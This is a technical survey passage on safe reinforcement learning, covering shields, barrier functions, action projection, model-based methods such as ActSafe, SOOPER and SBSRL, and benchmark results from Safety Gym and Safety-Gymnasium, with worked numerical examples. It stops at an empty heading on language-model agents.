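For problems with a finite number of states, a program can calculate the safe set exactly. A *shield* is a check based on this calculation, which usually relies on an *abstraction*, a simplified model that groups many real situations into one state. The program starts with every state that is not itself a failure and repeatedly removes states in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. When there are no more states to remove, those left form the model's largest safe set. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to a state in this set.

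Suppose a car's state consists of its speed and the number of free cells in front of a wall. At each step, the car can slow down by at most 1 and then moves forward by its new speed. With two free cells and a speed of 3, it can slow to 2 and reach the wall without crashing, but on the next step it can only slow to 1, so it crashes. The first round of the calculation removes the state at the wall with a speed of 2, and the second removes the state two cells away with a speed of 3. With three free cells and the same speed, the car can slow to 2, then to 1, and then stop at the wall, so that state remains.

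The shield uses no estimates from the deep learner, so it stays valid however badly training goes. But its proof applies to a model in which the car can always slow down by 1 per step. If ice prevents this on a real road, the shield may permit a speed from which the car cannot stop.

The number of states also limits this approach, because even a robot arm with seven joints has too many states for such a calculation. If the agent relies on a camera, the shield also needs a component to locate obstacles. In 2021, Nathan Hunt and colleagues combined formally verified safety rules with an object detector. The rules protect the agent only if the detector finds the objects correctly.

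Filters based on *control barrier functions* handle a continuous problem without dividing it into cells. A barrier function *h(s)* is positive inside a known safe set and zero at its edge. In a simple version, the filter permits only actions that reduce *h* by no more than a fixed fraction in one step. If *h* is the distance from a wall and the fraction is 10%, a robot 10 m away may move at most 1 m closer, and a robot 1 m away at most 0.1 m closer.

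The robot must also be able to follow this rule from every permitted state. A heavy robot may be unable to brake that quickly, so its barrier function has to account for speed as well as distance. The proof usually requires a good model of the robot's movements, and it does not directly apply if a network learns the barrier function from samples.

### How a filter affects learning

Even a filter that never fails can make learning harder. Many filters, including the safety layer, use *action projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of including this step in training.

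In the *safe environment* version, the projection is part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem. The learning algorithm stays the same, and its critic evaluates the proposed action. In the *safe policy* version, the projection is the policy's last layer, and the critic evaluates the corrected action. The learner then has to calculate how a small change to the proposed action would change the corrected one.

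Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best policies in the two versions earn the same return. For some algorithms, the two versions also learn identically. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, uses a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates states but not actions. If both versions of A2C start with the same weights, they make the same updates.

The versions differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, because both lose information when the check replaces several unsafe actions with the same safe action. Suppose the highest safe speed is 1, the best speed is 0.5, and the policy outputs 3. The robot moves at 1, just as it would if the policy had output 1.5.

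In the safe environment version, proposals of 1.5 and 3 have the same consequences, so a perfect critic gives them the same value and the policy gets no signal to slow down. A real critic is imperfect, and its errors may happen to move the policy out of this flat region.

In the safe policy version, the critic evaluates the actual speed of 1 and can assign a higher value to slower speeds. But changing the proposal slightly, from 3 to 2.9, still produces a speed of 1, so the gradient through the projection is zero and the policy does not change. With several action dimensions, the learner loses only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

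A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. With a weight of 1 and a corrected action of 1, a proposal of 3 has a penalty of 4, while a proposal of 1.5 has a penalty of 0.25. The penalty therefore favors proposals closer to the safe set.

The safe policy version can add the same penalty directly to the policy's training loss. This pushes proposed actions only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total of all future penalties, so that the policy also takes later corrections into account. In their illustrations, this brought the policy into the interior of the safe set.

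They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They calculated the sets of safe actions separately from the learner, and trained each method seven times on each task. With TD3, an improved version of DDPG, the plain safe environment version clearly earned more reward on three of the four tasks. Several runs of the plain safe policy version never converged, even though the projection corrected their unsafe actions.

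The remedies solved most of these convergence problems. On every task, at least one improved safe policy version matched or beat the safe environment version with penalties. But the main comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, so an engineer would have to tune similarly to get these results. The safe policy versions also took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

With A2C, penalties greatly improved the results for the pendulum and the quadrotor but slightly reduced the return on the obstacle course. In theory, a penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. But a policy that explores at random is penalized whenever it comes too close to the edge of the safe set. The shortest route on the obstacle course runs close to the obstacles, so the penalty may have pushed the policy towards a longer one.

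## Can a learned model with uncertainty estimates keep exploration safe?

A learned model can keep exploration safe if the true dynamics always lie within its stated uncertainty. Researchers can prove this for Gaussian processes under strong assumptions. On large problems, they use neural ensembles instead and assume their uncertainty is wide enough.

### Planning for every plausible model

Shields and simulation-based filters need a model that someone supplies in advance. *Model-based* methods learn one during exploration. They assume that the next state is

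$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\text{noise}$$

where *f* is unknown. After each episode *n*, the agent fits a model to its data and works out the set $\mathcal F_n$ of all functions that are still plausible. It may use a policy π only if

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n} J_C(\pi,f)\le d$$

where $J_C(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost that π would have if *f* were the true dynamics. If the true dynamics belong to the set, the true cost cannot exceed this maximum, so the policy is safe.

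Suppose a car's learned model is uncertain about how well the tyres grip. Across the plausible grip levels, taking a corner fast has an expected cost between 0 and 0.4. The worst case exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the car is not allowed to try it. A few slower laps rule out the lowest grip levels, which reduces the worst case to 0.05, and the car is then allowed to take the corner fast.

The agent therefore needs data both to find policies with a higher reward and to get more policies past the safety test. The slow laps earn little reward, but without their data, no policy that corners fast would pass the test.

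The maximum is difficult to compute because the agent would have to search through infinitely many functions. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, three algorithms from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, differ mainly in how they avoid this search.

### When a Gaussian process is calibrated

A calibrated Gaussian process keeps the true dynamics within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of its mean. For a confidence of at least 1 − δ, Vignola and colleagues set this multiplier to

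$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT}+1+\ln(D_s/\delta)\big)}$$

Here *B* bounds the complexity of the dynamics, $D_s$ is the number of state dimensions, and $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that *n* episodes of *T* steps can provide. With *B* = 1, $D_s$ = 4 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 6.5 when $\gamma_{nT}$ is 10 and about 15.5 when it is 100. These limits are much narrower than those in SafeMDP's proof.

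The safety proofs depend on several kinds of prior knowledge:

- *The kernel and the bound B.* The dynamics, or their difference from an initial guess, must belong to the class of functions that the kernel describes, with a complexity of at most *B*.
- *The noise.* Random disturbances must be independent and normally distributed, with the same variance everywhere. Vignola and colleagues could allow other types of noise, but their bound on the number of episodes would then grow exponentially with the length of an episode.
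- *A safe start.* The agent needs at least one policy that is safe before it has collected any data.

Data cannot fully confirm the first assumption. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, describes only very smooth functions, but a walking robot's speed changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground. If *B* is too small for the true dynamics, the limits may be too narrow in places the agent has not visited, and this may become clear only when the agent fails there.

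### ActSafe: explore first, earn reward later

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) splits learning into two stages. At first the agent ignores the reward and runs the safe policy it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. After a fixed number of episodes, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

The version with the proof keeps an explicit set of safe policies, much as SafeMDP keeps a set of safe states. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ that is already in it satisfies

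$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the highest cost of $\pi'$ under any plausible model, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper bound on the difference between the two policies' costs. The agent calculates $D$ from known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the cost.

This limit is extremely conservative. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and both Lipschitz constants are 1. If two policies' actions differ by only 0.0001 at every step, *D* is about 10. With a budget of 25, a policy with a worst-case cost of 15 could therefore be used to add only policies nearly identical to it.

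As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough exploration, the agent's final policy is also within ε of the best one it can reach by expanding the set a given number of times. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length raises the bound at least 64-fold. The theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum reward during exploration.

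As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement when states and actions are continuous. In their Gaussian-process experiments, they dropped the explicit set and tested each plan directly. Their program simulated each plan several times, drawing each next state at random from the model's predictions, and judged the plan by the least safe simulation. It also discouraged violations with a large penalty instead of forbidding them. The theorem does not cover this program, because a limited number of random simulations can miss a dangerous possibility.

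It still worked well on two small simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum below a maximum speed, and keeping a cart that carried a pole near the centre of its track. ActSafe explored each for ten episodes without breaking the limit. A version that planned with only the model's mean prediction was unsafe, but it reached a higher reward than ActSafe.

For robots that learn from camera images, the team replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and made three further changes that the proof does not cover:

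- The program adds λ times the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost. A large enough λ would make the estimate pessimistic, but As and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune.
- The optimisation method keeps every policy update within the constraint only if its estimates of cost have no systematic error. As and colleagues say they cannot formally meet this condition.
- The agent first collects data for 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, during which its safety does not count. The team argues that a robot could do this under supervision.

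After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than the other methods, including CPO, on navigation tasks with a budget of 25. The team ran each method ten times and estimated costs from 50 episodes at a time. ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that explores less cautiously. In a separate test on three tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded the budget once.

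Safety constraints can speed up exploration. On a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe succeeded after a million steps of exploration. A similar method with no safety constraint failed after the same number of steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues think ActSafe found the rewards sooner because it had a smaller area to search.

### SOOPER: switch to the safe policy in time

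ActSafe has to approve a whole policy before an episode begins. SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues propose, can start an episode with a policy that nobody has approved, because it tracks the cost as the episode unfolds. At step *t*, the agent takes its proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. $\bar Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the safe prior policy. If the action fails the test, the agent follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

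Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.4, and there is no discounting. An action with a pessimistic future cost estimate of 0.5 passes because the total is 0.9. If the next proposed action would bring the total to 1.05, the agent switches. Like the rollout-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested, this rule lets the agent take an action only if it will still have an acceptable way out afterwards.

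To avoid searching for the worst model, SOOPER predicts the prior policy's cost with the mean model and adds a penalty at every step. The penalty is the model's uncertainty multiplied by

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{D_s})\,\beta_N}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of a step. With γ = 0.99, four state dimensions, a noise level of 0.1, $\bar C$ = 1 and a multiplier $\beta_N$ of 6.5, λ is about 19,000. Even if the prior policy never incurred any cost, an action would pass with a budget of 1 only if the model's uncertainty averaged less than about 0.0000005 along the predicted path. An agent that used the weight in the proof would therefore hand over to the prior policy almost at once for a very long time.

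Wendl and colleagues proved that, with this weight and a calibrated model, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof goes step by step. When an action passes the test, the cost so far plus the worst-case cost of switching afterwards is below *d*, so the agent can switch at the next step and still meet the budget on average. If it never switches, its total cost stays below *d*.

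The prior policy's true future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy in every state, including states the prior policy would never enter by itself. This condition is demanding. For example, a driving policy trained only at low speeds may fail to recover from a skid at high speed.

#### Learning to need the prior policy less

SOOPER improves its own policy inside the learned model, where mistakes cause no harm. A simulated episode ends when the real agent would have to switch to the prior policy. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. If the prior policy would earn 4 and a safe route without switching would earn 10, the agent has a reason to learn that route.

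Because the switching rule deals with safety, the agent can learn with an ordinary algorithm that has no constraint. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while it learns the task. Wendl and colleagues proved that its regret over *N* episodes is at most of order

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N$$

where Γ is again an information gain. The proof compares the agent with the best safe policy under the same switching rule. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, the rule interrupts the best policy less often, so the loss from switching shrinks too.

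The average shortfall per episode tends to zero only if the information gain grows slowly. If it grew as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound would grow in proportion to *N* and no longer show that the agent improves. The result is useful for very smooth dynamics, where the gain grows only logarithmically, but may not be for rougher dynamics. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, the result covers the reward that the agent earns during learning.

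#### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues' implementation uses a neural ensemble instead of a Gaussian process. It also learns the reward and the cost, which the main theorems assume the agent knows. The proofs extend to unknown rewards and costs if the model's uncertainty about them is calibrated too.

The team trained prior policies on five simulated tasks under altered physics, then continued learning under the true physics. They ran each method five times and estimated the cost by averaging 128 trajectories. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that met the constraint.

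These averages, like the theorem, concern only the expected cost, so they say little about rare accidents.

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Training started from a prior policy learned in a simulator. Over five training runs, the reward rose to about twice the prior policy's, and the average cost stayed within the limit. In a second experiment, the team instead trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded movements of the real car and got similar results.

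SOOPER still met its constraints when the team added random disturbances to the actions, even though this noise did not fit the theorem's assumptions. On the cart-and-pole task, raising the uncertainty penalty made the agent meet its constraint more consistently but reduced its reward. When simulated episodes no longer ended at the switch, the agent did not learn to avoid switching and kept incurring high costs.

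### SBSRL: test a sample of models

Vignola and colleagues check policies against a finite set of models instead of searching for the worst model. Their algorithm, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL), draws *M* complete models at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. It allows a policy only if the policy's cost is at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ under all of them.

The true dynamics will almost never be on the list. But if at least one sampled model is within a small distance ζ of the truth for every state and action, a policy that is safe under that model is nearly safe in reality. The margin makes up for the remaining difference:

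$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\sqrt{D_s}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step. As data arrive, the algorithm trims each sampled model so that it stays within the Gaussian process's limits. The truth also lies within these limits, so trimming cannot move a model farther from it.

#### How many models the proof needs

The number of samples has to be large enough that one of them is probably close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues use a bound of

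$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-D_s(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

The function φ is defined so that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere with probability $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$. If $B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta)$ equals 5, then in one dimension a sample is close enough with a probability of at least $e^{-5}$, or about 1 in 148, and 444 samples are enough for 95% confidence.

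Every state dimension has to match at once, so the number rises exponentially:

| State dimensions | Models needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 444 |
| 2 | about 66,000 |
| 4 | about 1.5 billion |

The algorithm would have to check each policy under all of these models. Even an exponent of 5 may be optimistic, because ζ must be tiny to keep the margin small, and a smaller ζ makes φ larger. With four dimensions, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the margin is 200,000 times ζ, so ζ must be below 0.000005 to keep the margin below 1.

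Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. Their experiments support this for the tasks they tried, but the guarantee does not cover runs with fewer samples than the bound requires.

Given enough samples, every policy the agent uses provably has an expected cost within the budget, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that the Gaussian process is not calibrated, and the other covers the chance that the list does not contain a close enough model. With δ = 0.05, the overall confidence is therefore at least 90%.

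#### Exploring only when necessary

SOOPER's exploration bonus has a weight that someone must tune. SBSRL instead requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of model uncertainty, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the most rewarding safe policy already provides enough information, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy it knows.

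Vignola and colleagues proved that this happens after a finite number of episodes if the information gain grows slowly enough. The final policy is within ε of the best policy the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits it. If the agent starts with a policy that passes on the left, the theorem does not guarantee that it will find a better route on the right.

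In simulations with Gaussian processes, SBSRL met the safety constraint in every episode on a pendulum task and a cart-and-pole task and came close to the best possible reward. A version that tested policies only under the mean model violated the constraint on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes. These results come from five runs of each method.

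The hardware test used a race car with the same control rate as in the SOOPER experiments, and replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble. The agent started from recorded real-world drives and then learned online. Over three training runs, the agent's average reward rose above the initial policy's, and the agent stayed within the safety limit. A version that averaged the ensemble's cost predictions, instead of requiring all of them to be acceptable, had higher costs.

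### What the proofs lose with an ensemble

The teams switch to ensembles because Gaussian processes become too slow on large datasets. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so fitting one to the 5 million steps in ActSafe's image experiments would take 8 million times as long as fitting one to the race car's 25,000 recorded movements.

All three safety proofs assume that the true dynamics are among the plausible models. For a Gaussian process, this follows from the kernel, the bound *B* and the noise. No comparable result exists for ensembles, whose networks can all make the same wrong prediction. SBSRL's bound does not apply to ensembles either, because it concerns the number of random draws from a Gaussian process, not trained networks.

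Overconfidence would weaken SOOPER's test. Suppose the agent has used 0.8 of a cost budget of 1, and the prior policy's true future cost is 0.3, but the mean model predicts only 0.1. With a correct uncertainty penalty of 0.25, the total is 1.15 and the agent switches to the prior policy. If the ensemble's disagreement is a sixth of what it should be, the penalty is about 0.04 and the total is 0.94, so the agent takes the action even though its expected total cost is 1.1. The published ensemble that Singh tested was even more overconfident than the one in this example.

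As et al. and Wendl et al. suggest recalibrating the networks by adjusting their uncertainty estimates to match their errors on unseen data. Recalibration gives only an average guarantee, but the proofs require a uniform one. Tuning the penalty λ by hand on a real robot could also cause violations before λ is high enough.

SOOPER has some protection that does not depend on the ensemble, because it adds up the actual cost during an episode. As long as the predicted future cost is never negative, the agent switches to the prior policy by the time the discounted cost so far reaches the budget. It can still exceed the budget if the prior policy then incurs more cost. The image-based ActSafe and the ensemble version of SBSRL choose a policy before the episode and have no such check during it, so an overconfident model can affect the whole episode.

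### Using kernels for safety and a network for reward

Another option is to keep the neural network out of the safety calculation. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) trains a policy with deep reinforcement learning but uses kernels to learn a *barrier function*, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

This barrier is a function *b(s)* that is never negative and is high in dangerous states, the reverse of the control barrier functions used in some safety filters. It must meet three conditions:

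- It is at most η in the starting state.
- It is at least ν in every unsafe state.
- It rises by no more than *c* per step on average under the agent's policy.

A theorem that Harold Kushner published in 1967 then limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *T* steps:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}$$

If each episode stops at its first unsafe state, the average value of *b* at the end is at most η + *cT*. Every failed episode ends with a value of at least ν, so too many failures would push the average above this limit. The failure probability is therefore at most (η + *cT*)/ν. With η = 0.01, ν = 1, *c* = 0.0001 and *T* = 200 steps, this bound is 3%. With *c* = 0.005, it is 101%, which guarantees nothing.

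An agent that doesn't know the dynamics cannot calculate the average rise directly. Majumdar and colleagues estimate it with a *conditional mean embedding*, which predicts the average of *b* after an action using the values of *b* at recorded next states. Transitions that began with a similar state and action have the most influence. The barrier is a weighted sum of kernel functions, so a linear program can find suitable weights efficiently. The algorithm checks the result and repeats the calculation until it finds a valid barrier. During exploration, it replaces actions that would break the barrier's conditions.

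The method allows for problems in which no policy is completely safe, because the user chooses an acceptable failure probability.

Majumdar and colleagues show that the learned barrier converges to a true one as the amount of data grows. Like the Gaussian-process results, their result requires the unknown dynamics to belong to a known class of functions. It also assumes independent samples, which the algorithm draws at random from a replay memory. That memory contains little about regions the agent has avoided. Convergence also does not protect the agent at the start, when it has little data.

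In simulated control tasks, Majumdar and colleagues report higher rewards and lower safety costs than popular off-policy methods achieved.

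## How reliable have deep methods been in experiments?

When researchers run several deep methods on the same simulated tasks, many of the final policies exceed the safety budget. The results also depend on whose code they use. Most comparisons include only three to five training runs per method, too few to reveal rare failures.

### Safety Gym

Research teams used to test their methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) offered a common set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to compare CPO with Lagrangian methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

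The benchmark has 18 tasks with safety constraints. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangers such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The robot is a simple point-like vehicle, a car with two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

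An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step counts as 1 against a budget of 25. A policy can therefore stay within the budget even if 2.5% of its steps are unsafe.

Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's average cost per episode. They measured safety during training by the *cost rate*, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A run that meets the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run can meet this limit and still include 250,000 unsafe steps. The cost rate also doesn't show how much cost varies between episodes. A run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one with a steady cost of 25.

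The table shows averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO. TRPO is the unconstrained method that CPO extends.

| Method | Return | Final policy's cost above budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
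| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97–98% of PPO's excess cost, while CPO removed only about 41%. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, which were led by Joshua Achiam, a co-author of the Safety Gym paper. Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the failure-predicting network that had served as CPO's safety margin. They tuned each type of method by hand and warn that the results may not show its best performance.

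The Lagrangian methods sometimes kept costs low while learning little or none of the task. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian achieved none of the unconstrained return and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%. CPO achieved 55%, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

### Safety-Gymnasium

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym. They tested eight constrained methods on 20 navigation tasks similar to the originals and six tasks in which a robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The budget was again 25.

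Counting their published averages for the final policies gives the following results:

| Method | Navigation tasks over budget (of 20) | Speed tasks over budget (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian | 11 | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |

The other four methods each exceeded the budget on 9 to 13 navigation tasks. Altogether, 87 of the 160 combinations of method and navigation task ended over budget, compared with 4 of 48 on the speed tasks. Ji and colleagues found that performance fluctuated more on the navigation tasks, which are much more random.

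PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget on 14 navigation tasks, but on six of these it earned less than a tenth of unconstrained PPO's return.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a serious violation. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost across the six speed tasks was 98% of the budget, but its cost on the humanoid robot alone was 238% of the budget, or about 60 per episode.

The methods ranked differently during training. PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung far above and far below the budget more often than CPO's. The PID version spent less time far above the budget than PPO-Lagrangian, even though its final policies exceeded the budget on more navigation tasks.

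### Same method, different code

Ji and colleagues also compared their own code with other teams' versions of the same methods. On four navigation tasks, CPO exceeded the budget every time in all three versions they tested. This supports Safety Gym's finding that CPO performs poorly on such tasks.

The advantage of Lagrangian methods was less consistent. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on all four tasks with OpenAI's code but on only two with Ji and colleagues' code. TRPO-Lagrangian gave three very different results on the humanoid speed task:

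| Version of TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost as a share of the budget | Return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' code | 238% | 0.72 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 79% | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's code | 1% | 0.05 |

One version was unsafe, another was safe and earned about the same return, and the third was safe but learned very little. A single set of results therefore cannot show how reliable the method itself is.

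Unconstrained methods vary in the same way. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a library of dozens of safe learning algorithms, built by the same group at Peking University. To check its code, the group compared its versions of unconstrained methods with those in two other libraries. On a simulated running robot, PPO's average return was about 3,500 in OmniSafe, 5,100 in Stable-Baselines3 and 6,300 in Tianshou. Some of this variation may come from tuning. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* notes that OmniSafe uses the same settings for every task, while Stable-Baselines3 adjusts them for each one.

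OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares costs during training for four constrained methods, with more than five training runs on each of four tasks. P3O and PCPO were relatively cautious, with lower costs and lower rewards. But the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can remove the most dangerous episodes. For example, if 995 episodes had zero cost and five had a cost of 500 each, those five would be about 14 standard deviations above the mean, so this rule would remove them all and leave an average cost of zero.

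### Unsafe during training or unsafe at the end

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared five methods and reported safety during training separately from the final policy's cost. The researchers trained each method three times per task. Besides the cost rate, they measured the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, because a long stay in a dangerous area can do more harm than several brief visits.

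One of their tasks draws the agent towards the centre of a forbidden area. Each episode lasts up to 50 steps, and the budget is 5. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC, a Lagrangian version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, gave these results:

| Measure | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate during training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Longest unsafe series, last third of training | 20% of an episode | 50% of an episode |
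| Final policy's average cost | 8.28 | 0.01 |

The second row shows the average over the worst tenth of the data-collection rounds. WCSAC produced a much safer final policy, but its agent spent longer periods in the forbidden area late in training, which testing only the final policies would not have shown.

The new measure can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had only short unsafe series late in training because it crossed the forbidden area by the shortest route, but its final policy still had a cost of 9, well above the budget.

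Eckel and colleagues also tested the five methods on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. Only three of the 15 combinations of method and task ended within budget. CPO met the budget on two tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian on one, so CPO did best here, unlike in Safety Gym.

On a navigation task called *PointGoal*, CPO's cost rate during training was about 0.01, or 10 per 1,000 steps. Its final policies had an average cost of 42.6 per episode. The worst half of the test episodes averaged 85.2, so the other half had zero cost. The team tested each final policy for only ten episodes, so a few different layouts could have changed the average considerably.

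Safety results are sometimes better when a reliable model is available. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared several model-based action checks on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all of them kept the agent safe. The rollout-based filter, SOOPER and SBSRL also met their safety limits in simulation, but the teams that developed them ran those trials.

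### What an average can hide

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit on expected cost still allows unsafe actions if they are rare on average, as with the CPO policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested. Reporting the worst episodes separately reveals this problem only if the test includes enough episodes, since the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode.

Published figures also leave out many of the violations during a method's development. Ray and colleagues' cost rate, for example, covers one training run but not the earlier tuning runs. If a team tries ten settings on a point robot and each run just meets the budget, tuning adds 2.5 million unsafe steps to the 250,000 in the final run. A team that works on a real robot has to count these steps. It also has to count any unsafe steps in a warm-up like ActSafe's, or in random episodes like those Dalal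 and colleagues used to train their safety layer.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fixed policy fails in each episode with the same unknown probability *p*, and the episodes are independent. The chance of completing *n* episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure probability consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

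After 1,000 episodes without a failure, a researcher can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such episodes, and one in a million takes about three million. The test conditions must also resemble those in which the robot will work.

These episodes test one trained policy, but training runs can differ greatly even with identical settings, as Bu and colleagues found with their simulated walker. Researchers therefore need many runs to find out whether a method reliably produces safe policies. If five runs all produce safe policies, the method could still fail in up to 45% of runs at the same confidence level, and with three runs the limit is 63%. Showing that fewer than about 5% of runs fail takes 59 runs without a failure.

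The rule also doesn't apply directly to training episodes, because the policy keeps changing in response to earlier ones. A run without failures can limit the average failure probability of all the policies used, but the latest policy may be much worse than that average. Suppose an agent uses a perfectly safe policy for 990 episodes and then a policy that fails 10% of the time for ten more. The chance of seeing no failures is 35%. If there are none, applying the 3/*n* rule to all 1,000 episodes would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the current policy's rate is 10%.

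Drawing random samples from a replay memory, as Majumdar and colleagues do, does not solve this problem, because the samples reflect the mix of policies that filled the memory rather than the current policy.

### Certifying a policy after training

After training ends, researchers can test the policy on new episodes. If it fails in 10 of 1,000 independent episodes, for example, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. This interval does not show which situations are dangerous.

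Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, propose a method that also looks for the dangerous situations. It does not need a model of the environment and works as follows:

1. Train a policy, and train a second network on the states it encounters. This network, a *variational autoencoder*, compresses each state into a short list of numbers and can generate new states from such lists.
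2. Run the policy repeatedly, and label each trajectory as safe or unsafe.
3. Use the labels to fit two boundaries in the compressed space. The stricter boundary allows a violation rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the looser one a rate of at most $\varepsilon_2$, at a chosen confidence level.
4. Generate states that lie between the boundaries, where safety is uncertain, and train the policy further from those states.

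The stricter region lies inside the looser one. Further training is meant to bring the two limits closer, which gives a more precise estimate of the policy's safety. Because the labels apply to whole trajectories, the method can also check rules that depend on more than one state, such as a limit on a car's average speed.

The guarantee assumes that every starting state is safe and that the sampled trajectories are representative of those the policy will produce in use. Prashant and Easwaran call the second assumption trivial, but it may fail when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. For example, if a delivery robot is tested only on dry roads, its certificate does not apply when it drives on ice.

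A certificate also applies only to the policy that produced the sampled trajectories. If training continues, including in step 4, the new policy needs new samples. The certificate does not cover training, when the agent may already have caused the failures that safe exploration is supposed to prevent. Collecting unsafe trajectories for the test can also be dangerous unless the team uses a simulator.

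### Language-model agents

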